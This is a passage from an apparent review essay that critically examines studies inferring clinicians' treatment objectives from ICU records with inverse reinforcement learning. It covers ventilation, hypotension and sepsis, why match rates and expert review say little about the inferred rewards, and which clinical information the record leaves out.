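Yu and colleagues inferred their seven weights from 566 admissions and tested the resulting policy on another 141. The weights *C*₁ to *C*₇ were 0.26, 0.06, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.02. The researchers took the two largest values to mean that doctors cared most about keeping vital signs in a normal range (*C*₁) and limiting further time on the ventilator (*C*₆).

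They also tried a reward in which all seven weights were 1/7. The policy for that reward matched 53.5% of the doctors' joint decisions on ventilation and sedation, compared with 53.9% for the inferred weights. The test set had about 150,100 ten-minute steps, so the difference is about 600 steps, or four per admission. Under the inferred weights, a further step on the ventilator counts 14 times as much as putting a patient back on it, whereas the two count the same under equal weights. The recorded decisions therefore provide little evidence for one set of weights over the other.

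Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, also think that a large range of weights may lead to similar policies. They suspect this is because the terms overlap. Removing the breathing tube too early disturbs the patient's vital signs and can also mean more hours on the ventilator, so a doctor trying to avoid one would act much like a doctor trying to avoid the other.

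Three sets of weights that Yu and colleagues drew at random matched only 14.1% to 23.5% of joint decisions. These failures also bear on the doubtful sign of *C*₆ in the printed formula. In all three random sets, the reward for a step off the ventilator (*C*₄) is larger than *C*₆, and the policies matched only 35% to 46% of ventilation decisions. In the two sets that matched over 99%, *C*₆ is at least as large as *C*₄. We would expect this pattern if the program rewarded keeping patients on the ventilator. Five sets of weights are too few to be sure, but if it did, the largest inferred weight means the opposite of what Yu and colleagues thought.

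Their other main conclusion was that clinicians pay more attention to heart rate and breathing rate than to oxygen criteria. They based this on a ranking of the patient features that most influenced the learned policy, with age, heart rate and breathing rate at the top. But the policy with equal weights had the same top three, so the ranking can't be evidence for the inferred weights.

Yu and colleagues labelled a case "expert" if staff inserted the breathing tube once and the patient then passed the breathing trials, and "non-expert" if the patient was intubated repeatedly. On sedation, their policy matched 44.5% of decisions in expert cases and 63.4% in non-expert cases, although one would expect the reverse. They suggest that experts' rewards are harder to derive. That may be true, but the labels depend on how patients fared, so a good doctor's case could be labelled non-expert because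 the patient was very sick. Sedation is also a poor test of this reward because the formula has no term for it, so none of the seven weights could reflect a wish to keep a patient comfortable.

### Blood pressure: what the doctors recognised

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez studied hypotension in 16,502 patients and tested their models on a fifth of them. The behaviour cloning policy they started from, which has no objective, matched the most decisions, at 73.69%. Adversarial IRL matched 71.08% with a flexible reward and 64.43% with a readable one.

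The readable reward had nontrivial values for about 73 of its 243 combinations of ranges. It penalised low blood pressure, low urine output and a high heart rate, and it rewarded normal to high blood pressure and good urine output. A practising intensivist who reviewed it agreed that the treatment was meant to raise blood pressure and urine output. The lower boundary for blood pressure, about 47 mm Hg, was lower than he expected, but he thought it could still make sense as a level to avoid, since a doctor might act at 55 to prevent a fall to 47.

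Between the extremes, the results were less convincing. In places the reward gave more weight to creatinine than to blood pressure. The intensivist found this odd because fluid and vasopressors affect blood pressure much more than creatinine. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suggest that the reward only approximates what drives the clinicians' behaviour. The extreme rewards were similar each time they ran the program, but the order of the intermediate ones varied. This is a serious limitation because a treatment objective includes how clinicians trade one benefit against another, and those trade-offs matter most for patients who are neither well nor close to death.

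Chang and colleagues got a clearer result by comparing two forms of reward on 9,404 intensive care stays. The additive reward, which has a separate curve for each measurement, rose once mean blood pressure passed 65 and fell once it passed 100. It also dropped when lactate rose above 2. Both curves broadly agree with a reward that clinicians had designed for *POPCORN* (2020), a study of reinforcement learning for hypotension. The linear reward increased with higher lactate, lower systolic pressure and deeper coma, which contradicts ordinary medical aims.

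Yet the linear reward matched 74.8% of decisions and the additive reward 74.7%. Chang and colleagues think the linear model went wrong because it fitted straight lines to curved relationships, and compensated by reversing the signs of related measurements. The additive model had faults too. It gave high rewards to a systolic pressure near 200, low blood oxygen and a heart rate of 20, and its policy prescribed higher doses than the clinicians did.

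They also tested whether their method could recover a known reward, using a simplified sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. A simulated doctor following the optimal policy generated 5,000 courses of treatment. The method was given the simulator's true rules for how patients respond and all the patient information the simulated doctor used. When the true reward was additive, the additive model's policy earned −0.894, close to the simulated doctor's −0.883, while the linear model's policy earned −6.449. The additive model's curves followed the true ones fairly closely. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but with hospital data the true rules are unknown and doctors don't always make the optimal choice.

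### Sepsis: an inferred objective that clinicians did not follow

In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang inferred rewards from 14,012 patients in MIMIC-III. They compared seven formulas, each with its own set of clinical indicators. The best one combined changes in blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time. Using past records rather than a trial, they estimated that its policy would lower mortality from 14.5% to 11.3%.

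Across the formulas, the learned policies gave about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than clinicians did. The clinicians' most common action combined high doses of both, while the policies tended to give medium doses. Yu and Huang take this as a sign that the policies use drugs only when necessary.

This makes it harder to read the reward as the clinicians' own. IRL assumes that clinicians were close to optimal under the inferred reward, so the best policy under that reward should resemble what they did. A gap this large could mean that clinicians overtreated by their own standards, but it could equally mean that they were pursuing something else or that the model misjudged what the drugs do. Yu and Huang also chose blood oxygen and clotting time because these measurements predicted death in a separate model. Doctors don't necessarily use fluid or vasopressors to change every measurement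 that predicts death, so part of this objective came from the analysts.

### What a match rate measures

Clinicians in intensive care most often decide to do nothing new. In the hypotension data for *POPCORN*, they gave neither fluid nor a vasopressor at roughly 85% of time points, so a program that never treated anyone would agree with them at all of those points. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) also reports that vasopressor doses were concentrated at zero, and explains that many patients with sepsis have adequate blood pressure and don't need the drug.

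In Chang and colleagues' study, the policy from the linear reward prescribed only fluids and never vasopressors, yet it had one of the two highest match rates. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also warn that some actions in their data are far more common than others. They therefore checked each dose level separately, and found that most errors were off by a single level but that the main mismatches occurred at high doses. At those doses a doctor accepts the drug's dangers to raise blood pressure, so these decisions probably reveal the most about the objective.

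Treatments also often stay the same from one step to the next. Suppose a vasopressor runs for 20 hours, or 40 half-hour steps, and staff change the dose level at four of them. A rule that repeats the previous level matches 36 of the 40 steps, or 90%, but misses every change. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) calls such a rule a "copycat policy" and shows that it can predict an expert's actions well, even on new data, without any information about the situation. Models of clinicians can easily learn this rule if the earlier treatment is one of their inputs. The sepsis models in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (2024), for example, used the doses from the previous four hours.

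The high match in the ventilator study probably reflects how rarely a patient's ventilator status changes from one step to the next. The inferred weights matched 99.7% of ventilation decisions and the equal weights 99.6%. The model's input included whether the patient was already on the ventilator, and test admissions averaged about 1,065 steps. If staff changed the ventilator status two or three times per admission, a rule that always repeated the current status would match 99.7% to 99.8% of decisions. Riachi and colleagues call the high match unsurprising for this kind of data. They recommend measuring precision (the share of predicted changes that were real) and recall (the share of real changes that the model predicted).

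The inferred weights almost always matched clinicians' ventilation decisions, so their joint score depends on sedation. For sedation, the inferred weights matched 54.2% of decisions, the equal weights 53.9% and one of the random sets 54.1%. That random set matched only 34.9% of ventilation decisions, so agreement on sedation did not distinguish clearly poor weights from the inferred ones.

A low match rate can mislead as well. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports that models predicted vasopressor doses better than fluid doses, possibly because vasopressor doses are more often zero, or because the amount of fluid depends more on the individual clinician. It also notes that a range of doses may have similar effects on the same patient. If two doses work equally well, a doctor's choice between them reveals nothing about the objective, and a model that picks the other one gets a lower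 match rate even though its choice was just as good.

Chang and colleagues state that accuracy in this setting does not show how good the learned reward is, because a policy can score well merely because training kept it close to behaviour cloning. A more useful test would compare each model with a rule that repeats the last treatment and count only the steps at which clinicians changed the treatment.

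### Why many rewards fit the same decisions

Even perfect agreement with clinicians would not establish their objective. The simplest reason is that doubling every reward doubles the value of every treatment, so the best treatment stays the best. In a model where clinicians choose better treatments more often but not always, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling α, the number that sets how reliably they choose the better treatment. The data therefore cannot separate how much clinicians care from how consistently they act. Yu and colleagues fixed the scale by making their weights add up to 1. Chang and colleagues rescaled the curves from hospital data so that different models had similar ranges. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that the size of an inferred reward has no meaning on its own.

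Adding 1 to every reward leaves decisions unchanged only if treatment doesn't affect the number of steps. Hospital stays end with discharge or death, and treatment can affect when that happens. If each half-hour step earns an extra point, a treatment that prolongs the stay becomes more attractive, even if it doesn't help the patient.

Shaping is harder to detect. Riachi and colleagues give the general form, which comes from work by Ng and colleagues in 1999:

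*R*′(*s*,*a*,*s*′) = *R*(*s*,*a*,*s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here Φ can be any function of the patient's state. Suppose the true reward *R* gives 100 points for survival only. Let Φ be 10 when blood pressure is at least 65, and 0 when it is lower or the stay has ended. If γ = 1, the new reward adds 10 points whenever pressure rises to 65 or above during the stay and subtracts 10 whenever it falls below. As with the shaping term in adversarial IRL, the changes cancel over a whole stay except for a fixed starting amount. The best policy is therefore the same as before, even though the new reward looks like that of a doctor who cares a great deal about blood pressure. If Φ were −10 instead of 10, the reward would appear to favour low blood pressure, and the decisions would still be identical.

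Restricting the reward to the right form may not be enough to recover it. In one of the simulations by Chang and colleagues, the true reward and the fitted model were both linear. With γ = 0.5, the fitted model's policy gave almost perfect treatment, earning 0.343 against the simulated doctor's 0.345, but the inferred slope for glucose had the wrong sign.

### Can an expert pick the right reward?

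Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez know that other readable rewards might fit equally well. They argue that the method gives clinicians a starting point, and that people who inspect a reward will see if it isn't sensible. Chang and colleagues also want the reward to be readable, so that experts can audit and change it.

Inspecting a reward is a worthwhile safeguard against using an absurd one to guide treatment. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the match rates could not separate the additive reward from the linear one, but any doctor would reject a reward for deeper coma. Inspection also caught the creatinine penalties.

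Expert review is a weaker way to find out what clinicians want. Both sets of weights in the ventilator study describe a reasonable doctor, so an expert would have no obvious reason to prefer one. The same is true of the survival reward and its shaped version, which adds a bonus for blood pressure. A reviewer can rule out rewards that no reasonable doctor would hold, but choosing among the remaining ones is difficult.

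Reviewers may also accept a reward function too readily. The intensivist found plausible explanations for the unexpected boundary at 47 mm Hg and for the ranges for heart rate, lactate and creatinine that differed from his own. He may have been right both times, but he saw only one reward function, and people looking for an explanation can usually find one. A proper test would show several intensivists a set of reward functions with similar match rates, including some deliberately altered ones, and ask them to choose among them without knowing which came from the data.

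Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez report that the review confirmed the goals the intensivist believed he and his colleagues had. If analysts keep the rewards that agree with such beliefs and treat the rest as fitting errors, they will mostly learn what doctors would have told them in an interview. Yet one reason for studying decisions was that practice can differ from what clinicians say. The creatinine penalty might be an artefact, or it might reflect a real habit of treating patients with failing kidneys differently, and analysts cannot tell which by inspection alone.

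More recent researchers expect less of the inferred reward. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* follows a line of work that treats a reward function as an imperfect observation of the underlying objective.

### Reading differences as bias or error

Two studies from 2024 used these methods to compare care, one between groups of patients and the other between individual courses of treatment. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a model on the treatment of one group with sepsis, such as men, and applying it to another, such as women. The model would predict how doctors might have treated the women under the policy they followed for the men. A gap between these predictions and the women's actual treatment would point to a difference in care.

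The MIMIC-IV data covered 9,306 patient encounters, recorded hourly for 72 hours around the presumed onset of sepsis. The paper reports the accuracy of behaviour cloning and plots average doses over time. Despite its title, it reports no inferred intentions, and it leaves the comparison between groups for future work. The cloning model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the plots, women tended to receive less vasopressor than men, while fluid doses were similar for most of the period.

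A difference in average doses could reflect bias, but it could also reflect differences in body size or in how ill the patients were. The proposed method would adjust for such differences using 40 features, mainly vital signs and laboratory results. An analyst who interprets any remaining gap as a difference in intent must assume that these features cover every medical reason for treating the groups differently, and that the drugs work equally well in both. The features omit existing heart disease, for example, even though vasopressors can injure the heart. Model errors could also contribute to the gap, since the model may predict less accurately for patients unlike those in its training data.

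In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues looked for poor decisions in the treatment of 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis from MIMIC-IV. They grouped the patients' conditions into 200 states and inferred a reward for each state. They then scored every decision by how far its expected next state fell short of the best available one. After discarding the courses of treatment with the worst average scores, they inferred the reward again from the rest. In the main analysis they discarded half of all courses. If that many departed from the consensus, the consensus may have been weak.

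The discarded courses were not significantly more or less likely to end in death in hospital (*p* = 0.29 for hypotension and 0.51 for sepsis). Bovenzi and colleagues reply that death is only one outcome and that patients start out in different conditions. That is true, but it leaves little independent evidence that the discarded decisions were bad. The worst-scoring courses tended to end in states with lower rewards, but those rewards were inferred from the same clinicians' decisions.

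In hypotension, the treatment of Black patients fell further short of the inferred standard than that of White patients, by 0.0098 on a scale where state rewards run from −1 to 1 (*p* = 0.026). Differences by insurance and marital status were also significant in hypotension, but none of these differences was significant in sepsis. The introduction reports the pattern for sepsis, while the results and discussion report it for hypotension. Bovenzi and colleagues link the finding to earlier evidence of racial disparities in care and acknowledge that age may explain some of the other differences.

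Calling such a gap a difference in quality assumes that the majority was right and that the record is complete. Bovenzi and colleagues explicitly assume a clear consensus, but admit that real practice varies with training, patients and resources. Their sepsis model described patients by heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and inhaled oxygen, and was used to assess treatments including antibiotics. It could make a doctor look careless for withholding antibiotics because the patient was already taking them or because tests had ruled out a bacterial infection.

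The sepsis rewards themselves also needed review by clinicians. After the discarding step, the 25 states with the highest rewards had an average inhaled oxygen level of 100%, with no variation. Room air is 21% oxygen, and patients who need pure oxygen are usually very ill. Bovenzi and colleagues describe the best states as closer to clinical norms, and cite the change in recommended treatments as evidence that the reward had really changed. That change shows that the two rewards differ, but not that the second is closer to what the doctors wanted. Clinicians could check this by judging the treatment in the full charts of some discarded and some retained cases, without knowing which were which.

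## What do clinicians act on that the record leaves out?

Reviewers who read a patient's full chart would learn a lot that the models weren't given, but not everything the clinicians knew. An analyst can retrieve information from the files if the table omits it, but not if nobody wrote it down.

### What staff see at the bedside

Clinicians look at the patient as well as the monitor. *From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026) lists several things that notes may contain but structured data cannot represent: the overall impression of the patient, the work of breathing, the blood supply to the skin and the observed response to a treatment.

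*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) measured one such impression, nurses' worry about their patients. Nurses on four ordinary hospital wards scored it for each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and whenever it changed, giving scores for 31,159 patient-shifts. The usual risk of a deterioration requiring intensive care was 0.15% per patient-day. The risk was 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a score of 4.

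Worry also affected what staff did. When a score rose to 2 during a shift, nurses called a doctor or other provider in 93% of cases, and the provider came to the bedside in 29%. At a score of 4, the figures were 98% and 43%. Such calls can lead to a transfer, so worry may partly cause the outcome it predicts, and the study may overstate the nurses' foresight. For inferring objectives, though, their influence on care matters more. The nurses wrote their scores on separate forms, so an analyst with only the medical record would have seen the results of the worry but not the worry itself.

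Breathlessness in intensive care provides similar evidence. Demoule, Baptiste and colleagues (2024), in *Dyspnea is severe and associated with a higher intubation rate*, studied 259 patients with acute respiratory failure who rated their own breathing discomfort. Doctors later intubated 45% of those in the analysis. After adjustment for blood pressure, heart rate and oxygenation, the rate of intubation was about twice as high with moderate breathlessness and 2.6 times as high when it was severe. Yet the median breathing rate was 30 per minute in patients without breathlessness and 33 in those with severe breathlessness, and the median illness severity score was the same, so a model with only the usual variables would hardly have distinguished the two groups.

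Breathlessness was not one of the trial's criteria for intubation, so the doctors may have reacted to something that occurred alongside it. But the criteria did include signs that the breathing muscles were working hard, which someone has to detect by looking at the patient.

Clinicians' impressions are not always accurate. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite a study of 303 critically ill patients in which doctors' predictions of six-month mortality scored 0.76 (0.5 is chance), and 0.90 when the doctors felt confident. *The simple observational critical care studies* found only moderate accuracy within three hours of admission, with no significant difference between students, nurses and doctors. But an impression can explain a decision even if it is wrong. If a doctor raises a dose because the patient looks grey, the patient's appearance is the reason, whether or not it was a sign of danger.

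Some of this information is in the hospital's files. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, nurses document concerns throughout the record, for example in comments on flowsheets (the charts of regular measurements), but other staff rarely view them. A table of vital signs and laboratory results omits these comments. The systematic review *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* found 37 signs and symptoms behind nurses' worry, and reports that nurses often describe worry before vital signs change. Its evidence was retrospective, so it depended on what people had written down or remembered and may have missed concerns that nurses only mentioned aloud.

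### When the aim is comfort

Goals of care are what the patient, family and staff have agreed treatment should achieve. If the goal is comfort, stopping a vasopressor can be the right decision even when blood pressure is dangerously low.

A patient's wish for comfort changes what the doctor is trying to achieve, whereas from a bedside sign such as grey skin the doctor learns only about the patient's condition. If the record omits that wish and an analyst fits one reward function to patients who had it and patients who did not, the function may describe an objective that no clinician had for any patient.

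Guidelines call for more support in septic shock when lactate is high, but doctors may reduce support for equally ill patients who are moving to comfort care. Without labels for goals of care, the two groups look alike in the data. Ren and Liao (2026) call this problem the palliative confounder in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. A model trained on these data may learn to recommend less treatment as patients get worse, which they call toxic mimicry.

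They trained two models on patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, using 44 features and up to six four-hour steps of history. The Medical Decision Transformer imitates clinicians by predicting their doses from the patient's readings, the earlier doses and the total future reward. The Historical Causal Transformer does not receive the earlier doses and learns partly by reinforcement learning. The Medical Decision Transformer did better on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in predicting doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for the Historical Causal Transformer, and its estimated value in off-policy evaluation was slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4.

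Ren and Liao then altered readings in the test data to see how the recommended doses changed. In one audit, they set lactate to 15 levels from low to very high and left everything else unchanged. As lactate increased, the causal model's total recommended treatment rose steadily, by about 10%. The imitation model's total fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at the highest levels.

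In another audit, the team lowered the blood pressure values fed to the models, first alone and then while raising heart rate and lactate. A patient with all three changes is sicker, so the vasopressor dose should rise more steeply. The causal model's dose rose more steeply, but the imitation model's response was almost identical in both cases. When the team applied the models to MIMIC-IV without retraining, the imitation model's dose was lower for the sicker patients.

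The remaining audit added random noise to creatinine, which Ren and Liao consider unimportant for these doses. Averaged over five training runs, the imitation model's doses changed by 0.060 and the causal model's by 0.032. This audit is the least convincing because failing kidneys can be a good reason to hold back fluid, so some response to creatinine may be appropriate.

The lactate result is worrying, particularly because the model that failed had the better standard scores. It is less certain that comfort care caused the result, because the data had no goals-of-care labels and Ren and Liao inferred the cause from the pattern. Their abstract describes a fall in vasopressor dose, but the lactate audit measured fluid and vasopressor together. Perhaps doctors gave less fluid to patients with high lactate because they had already received a lot. The audit also raises lactate while keeping blood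 pressure the same, a combination that may be rare in real patients. Ren and Liao acknowledge that they assumed each reading could change independently.

A direct test would remove the patients with orders to limit treatment, retrain the imitation model and see whether the fall disappears. Databases record at least some of the information needed. *Switching from controlled to assisted ventilation based on oxygenation thresholds and PEEP* excluded MIMIC-IV patients with a do-not-resuscitate order, and Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, excluded patients receiving comfort care from a database covering 208 American hospitals. So when formal orders are missing from a model's table, it is often because the analysts left them out.

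Formal orders are only a rough guide to the aim of treatment, though. A patient may refuse resuscitation but want every other treatment. Doctors may also start to hold back treatment while a family is still deciding, and this would appear only in the notes, if anywhere.

The proposed remedy is hard to assess too. Withholding the earlier doses seems sensible, because it stops the model from continuing a reduction that has already begun. Like Chang and colleagues' method, this one also uses inverse propensity weights, so that common but misleading doses count for less. But if most patients with low blood pressure and high lactate receive full treatment, withdrawal is uncommon among them and the weights make it count for more. The method also penalizes overvaluing doses that the data do not contain.

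One part of the training also counts an error 21 times as heavily when the clinician gave an appreciable dose as when the clinician gave almost none. This makes the model less likely to copy zero doses, whatever the reason for them. Ren and Liao compared only two complete models, so their results can't show which change helped.

None of these changes gives the model information about the goal of a patient's treatment. At best, it will assign every patient the doses appropriate for survival, including patients who chose comfort. Ren and Liao regard their audits as a safety screen and say that a policy that passes them would still need testing in patients. They also note that both databases come from one hospital, and that they have not checked how much the results for lactate and blood pressure vary between training runs.

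### Beds, staffing and local habit

Ren and Liao cite a systematic review in which the share of intensive care deaths that followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%. Differences in illness are unlikely to explain such a range, so local custom probably matters a great deal. By contrast, *Predictors of failure with high-flow nasal oxygen therapy in COVID-19 patients*, a study of 259 patients, found little variation between centres in the decision to intubate.

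There is less evidence about beds and staffing, perhaps because researchers rarely have the data. *Effect of Early vs. Delayed or No Intubation on Clinical Outcomes* reports that a hospital in Athens expanded from 30 to 72 intensive care beds in early 2020 and never filled them all at once. Doctors there could intubate early without worrying about running out of beds, but an individual patient's readings would not show this. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* suggests that nurses' workload may affect how they perceive risk, but the study did not measure workload.

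Hospitals generally keep bed counts and rosters in administrative systems separate from the patient's record. These are difficult to reconstruct from the public databases. MIMIC shifts each patient's dates by a different random amount to protect privacy, so an analyst can't tell which patients were in the unit on the same day.

Recorded decisions also come from many clinicians rather than one. In the study by Romero-Brufau and colleagues, a nurse formed the impression and a provider decided whether to come. Two nurses scoring the same patient gave the same score 70% of the time, but agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. Independent reviewers confirmed 68% of the possible deteriorations identified by nurses with less than a year's experience, and 79% of those identified by more experienced nurses. Martin-Loeches and Cai write that doctors and nurses who document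 the same patient may disagree.

A dose can change at eight in the evening because a more cautious doctor has come on duty. The hospital's system may log who entered the change, but that person may be a nurse carrying out someone else's order.

### A test order as a sign of worry

The decision to order a laboratory test shows something about the clinician, apart from what the result shows about the patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, separated the two using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the 272 kinds of test they examined, merely having an order for the test was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. In a further comparison of 174 tests, the timing of the orders predicted survival better than the results did for 118.

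The main example is the white blood cell count, which can be abnormal in infection and many other illnesses. Among patients tested at four in the morning with a normal result, 85.4% survived. Among those tested at four in the afternoon, 93.0% survived with an abnormally low result and 91.4% with a high one. The survival gap arises because doctors mostly see sick patients at night, so even a normal result at that hour usually comes from a patient they were worried about.

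Most of these patients were not in intensive care, where the hour of a test means something different. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals routinely take blood early in the morning so results are ready for doctors' rounds. A test outside this routine is more likely to reflect concern about the patient. The review also describes a daily pattern in critically ill patients' glucose levels. Researchers first thought it was a biological rhythm, but it came at least partly from more frequent testing of sicker patients.

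The frequency of measurement is informative in intensive care too. Wan and colleagues used 63,285 admissions to predict death or cardiac arrest at least 12 hours ahead. Predictions based on how often nurses recorded observations scored 0.67, the same as a standard warning score based on vital signs and alertness. A model combining the two scored 0.71. Patients who later died or had a cardiac arrest averaged 35 recorded blood pressure readings, compared with 22 for the others.

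Hospital files usually record when tests were done, but a typical table of states omits those times. If the last lactate result was 2.1 and nobody has repeated the test, the analyst carries 2.1 forward, and it looks the same as a new result of 2.1. A public database may also omit some timing information. The one used by Wan and colleagues gives minutes since admission but not the time of day, so an analyst can't tell which tests were done at night.

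Most studies that infer objectives count only fluids, drugs or ventilation as actions, but ordering a test is also a decision with a purpose. For example, a doctor who leaves the dose unchanged but keeps checking lactate is doing more than one who has stopped checking.

### What a four-hour average hides

Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 70, 50, 72 and 76 mm Hg at four hourly readings, and the doctor starts norepinephrine, a vasopressor, when it reaches 50. A table that averages readings over four-hour steps shows a pressure of 67, so the doctor appears to have treated a patient whose pressure was already above 65. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, raised this objection to a well-known system for sepsis treatment. Vasopressors act almost at once, so the fall, the drug and the recovery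 can all fit inside one step. An algorithm could then learn that patients with normal pressure should receive the drug.

Starting a new step with each treatment decision would avoid some of this, but most studies use steps of fixed length. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 earlier sepsis studies, ten of them as using only four-hour steps. (One of the ten, by Jeter and colleagues, used one-hour steps.) Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III. For each length, they trained a model to predict clinicians' treatment, learned a policy aimed at survival, and estimated its value from the records. They also converted doses between step lengths so they could test policies on the same data.

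The one-hour and two-hour policies were the best and most stable overall when a fixed nearest-neighbour model represented the clinicians' behaviour, but no step length was consistently best when a neural network represented it. The differences were small. On hourly test data, the nearest-neighbour policies scored 95.8, 96.3, 97.6 and 93.3 for steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and the clinicians scored 94.1, on a scale where 100 means every patient survives. The high score for four-hour steps was based on an effective sample of only about 26 stays.

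With shorter time steps, each stay contains more decisions, so a new policy has more chances to differ from what the clinicians did and fewer stays are useful for evaluating it.

Predicting clinicians' treatment would not have exposed the problem with long steps. Averaged across the possible treatments, the prediction score was 0.77 for one-hour steps and 0.81 for four-hour steps. The two tasks differ slightly because the amount of fluid in each dose level depends on the step length, but a researcher who looked only at this score would have chosen four-hour steps. Sun and Tang compared policies with a stated reward, so their study does not show how much the step length would change an inferred objective.

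They also took the state from one step and the treatment from the next. This keeps the drug's effect out of the state used to explain the choice of drug. But if the pressure falls and the doctor responds within the same step, the state, which comes from the step before, doesn't show the fall.

Hourly steps can hide events too. *Effect of immediate initiation of invasive ventilation on mortality*, which used MIMIC-IV, warns that hourly averaging may have removed extreme but valuable readings. The study also used no chest imaging, and it left out blood gas results because many were missing. Doctors deciding whether to ventilate may well have used both.

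An analyst can recover much of this detail because the databases store individual readings with their times. But the data won't show a fall that began and ended between two recorded readings, which the doctor may have seen on the monitor.

### Treatments that the record gets wrong

The methods described so far assume that the patient received the recorded treatment. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, give several reasons why this may be false, including late charting, coding mistakes and differences between what a doctor orders and what staff deliver. They add that error rates may depend on how ill the patient is. Sometimes a treatment has no direct entry, and *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* explains that analysts often have to infer treatments from indirect traces. Whether those traces are missing may depend on the treatment itself.

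Bian and colleagues use the patient's next state as a clue to the treatment actually given. If the record shows no fluid but the next readings look like those of patients who received it, the method assigns a higher probability that fluid was given. In simulations with 5% to 30% of treatments misrecorded, standard methods gave biased estimates of a policy's value, while the new method's estimates were close to the true value.

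They then applied it to 500 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, where the only choice at each of 20 steps was whether to give fluid. The outcome was the SOFA score, which measures organ failure and is higher in sicker patients. The figures below are discounted totals, so 62 corresponds to about 6 points per step.

| Policy | Standard method (95% interval) | Allowing for misrecorded treatment (95% interval) |
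|---|---|---|
| Always give fluid | 66.3 (63.8–68.8) | 62.1 (60.2–64.0) |
| Give fluid if SOFA is at least 3 | 66.9 (64.3–69.6) | 65.9 (64.3–67.5) |
| Never give fluid | 67.2 (62.4–71.9) | 68.6 (67.0–70.2) |

The standard method could not separate the policies, whereas the new one clearly favoured always giving fluid. The assumption about recording can therefore change the conclusion, but this does not show that the new conclusion is right. Nobody knows how many of these treatments were misrecorded. The new method also assumes that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. If a patient improves for a reason the record omits, the method may count the improvement as evidence of unrecorded fluid.

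If an entry is wrong, the hospital's files may not contain the true treatment at all. But when staff deliver something different from what was ordered, the files may hold both the order and the delivered dose. An analyst inferring objectives needs both, because the order is better evidence of what the doctor wanted, while the delivered dose is what affected the patient. A table with a single treatment column can include only one of them.

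## How does a missing sign change the objective that is inferred?

Suppose doctors always choose the treatment that suits the patient, but the record omits a sign they use to decide. An analyst who applies IRL to that record may attribute to chance what the doctors did for a reason. The analyst may also misestimate the effects of treatment, because the patients who received it differed from those who didn't. Both errors can arise in a single decision, even with unlimited data.

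### When a reason looks like chance

In the simplest example, from Benac and colleagues, treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. Doctors always give the best treatment. But the dataset omits blood pressure, so the analyst sees patients who look identical, of whom 25% received A and 75% received B.

Take the choice rule of Bayesian IRL, with α = 1 and no later steps to consider:

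Pr(B) = exp(*r*(B)) / [ exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)) ] = 0.75

B is three times as likely as A, so exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)) = 3, and the difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.10. The analyst concludes that B is worth 1.10 more than A for every patient and that a quarter of the doctors' decisions were errors, although none were.

The figure of 1.10 depends entirely on how common low blood pressure is. If 40% of patients had it, the same doctors with the same aim would seem to prefer B by only 0.41. At 50% they would seem indifferent, and at 60% they would seem to prefer A by 0.41. Doctors at two hospitals could agree completely about treatment and still seem to have opposite objectives because their patients differ. This is a serious problem when an objective inferred in one hospital is used in another.

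It also matters for treatment in the same hospital. A policy that maximises the inferred reward gives B to everyone, which is right for 75% of patients. A policy that copies the recorded frequencies gives A to a random quarter of patients and B to the rest, which is right for 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5%.

The softmax formula also has the kinder interpretation mentioned earlier, that choices look random because the doctors saw something the analyst didn't. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the economists' version, in which a person's reward for an action is *r*(*s*,*a*) + ε(*a*) and only the person knows ε(*a*). If the ε values follow an extreme value distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side), the share of people choosing each action follows the softmax formula exactly. On this account, B is better on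 average, but in a quarter of patients something unrecorded outweighs its advantage. This describes the doctors in the example fairly well, although a sign with only two values doesn't have the required distribution.

Low blood pressure can also last for hours, which violates the condition that hidden factors be independent from step to step. The economists' derivation further requires that these factors affect what happens to the patient next only through the action chosen. But doctors pay attention to most signs because those signs help predict what will happen next.

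### When the sign also predicts survival

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) describes doctors who choose treatment partly by how severe a patient's symptoms are. Severity also affects the chance of recovery, but nobody records it. Some invented numbers show how this can change an inferred objective.

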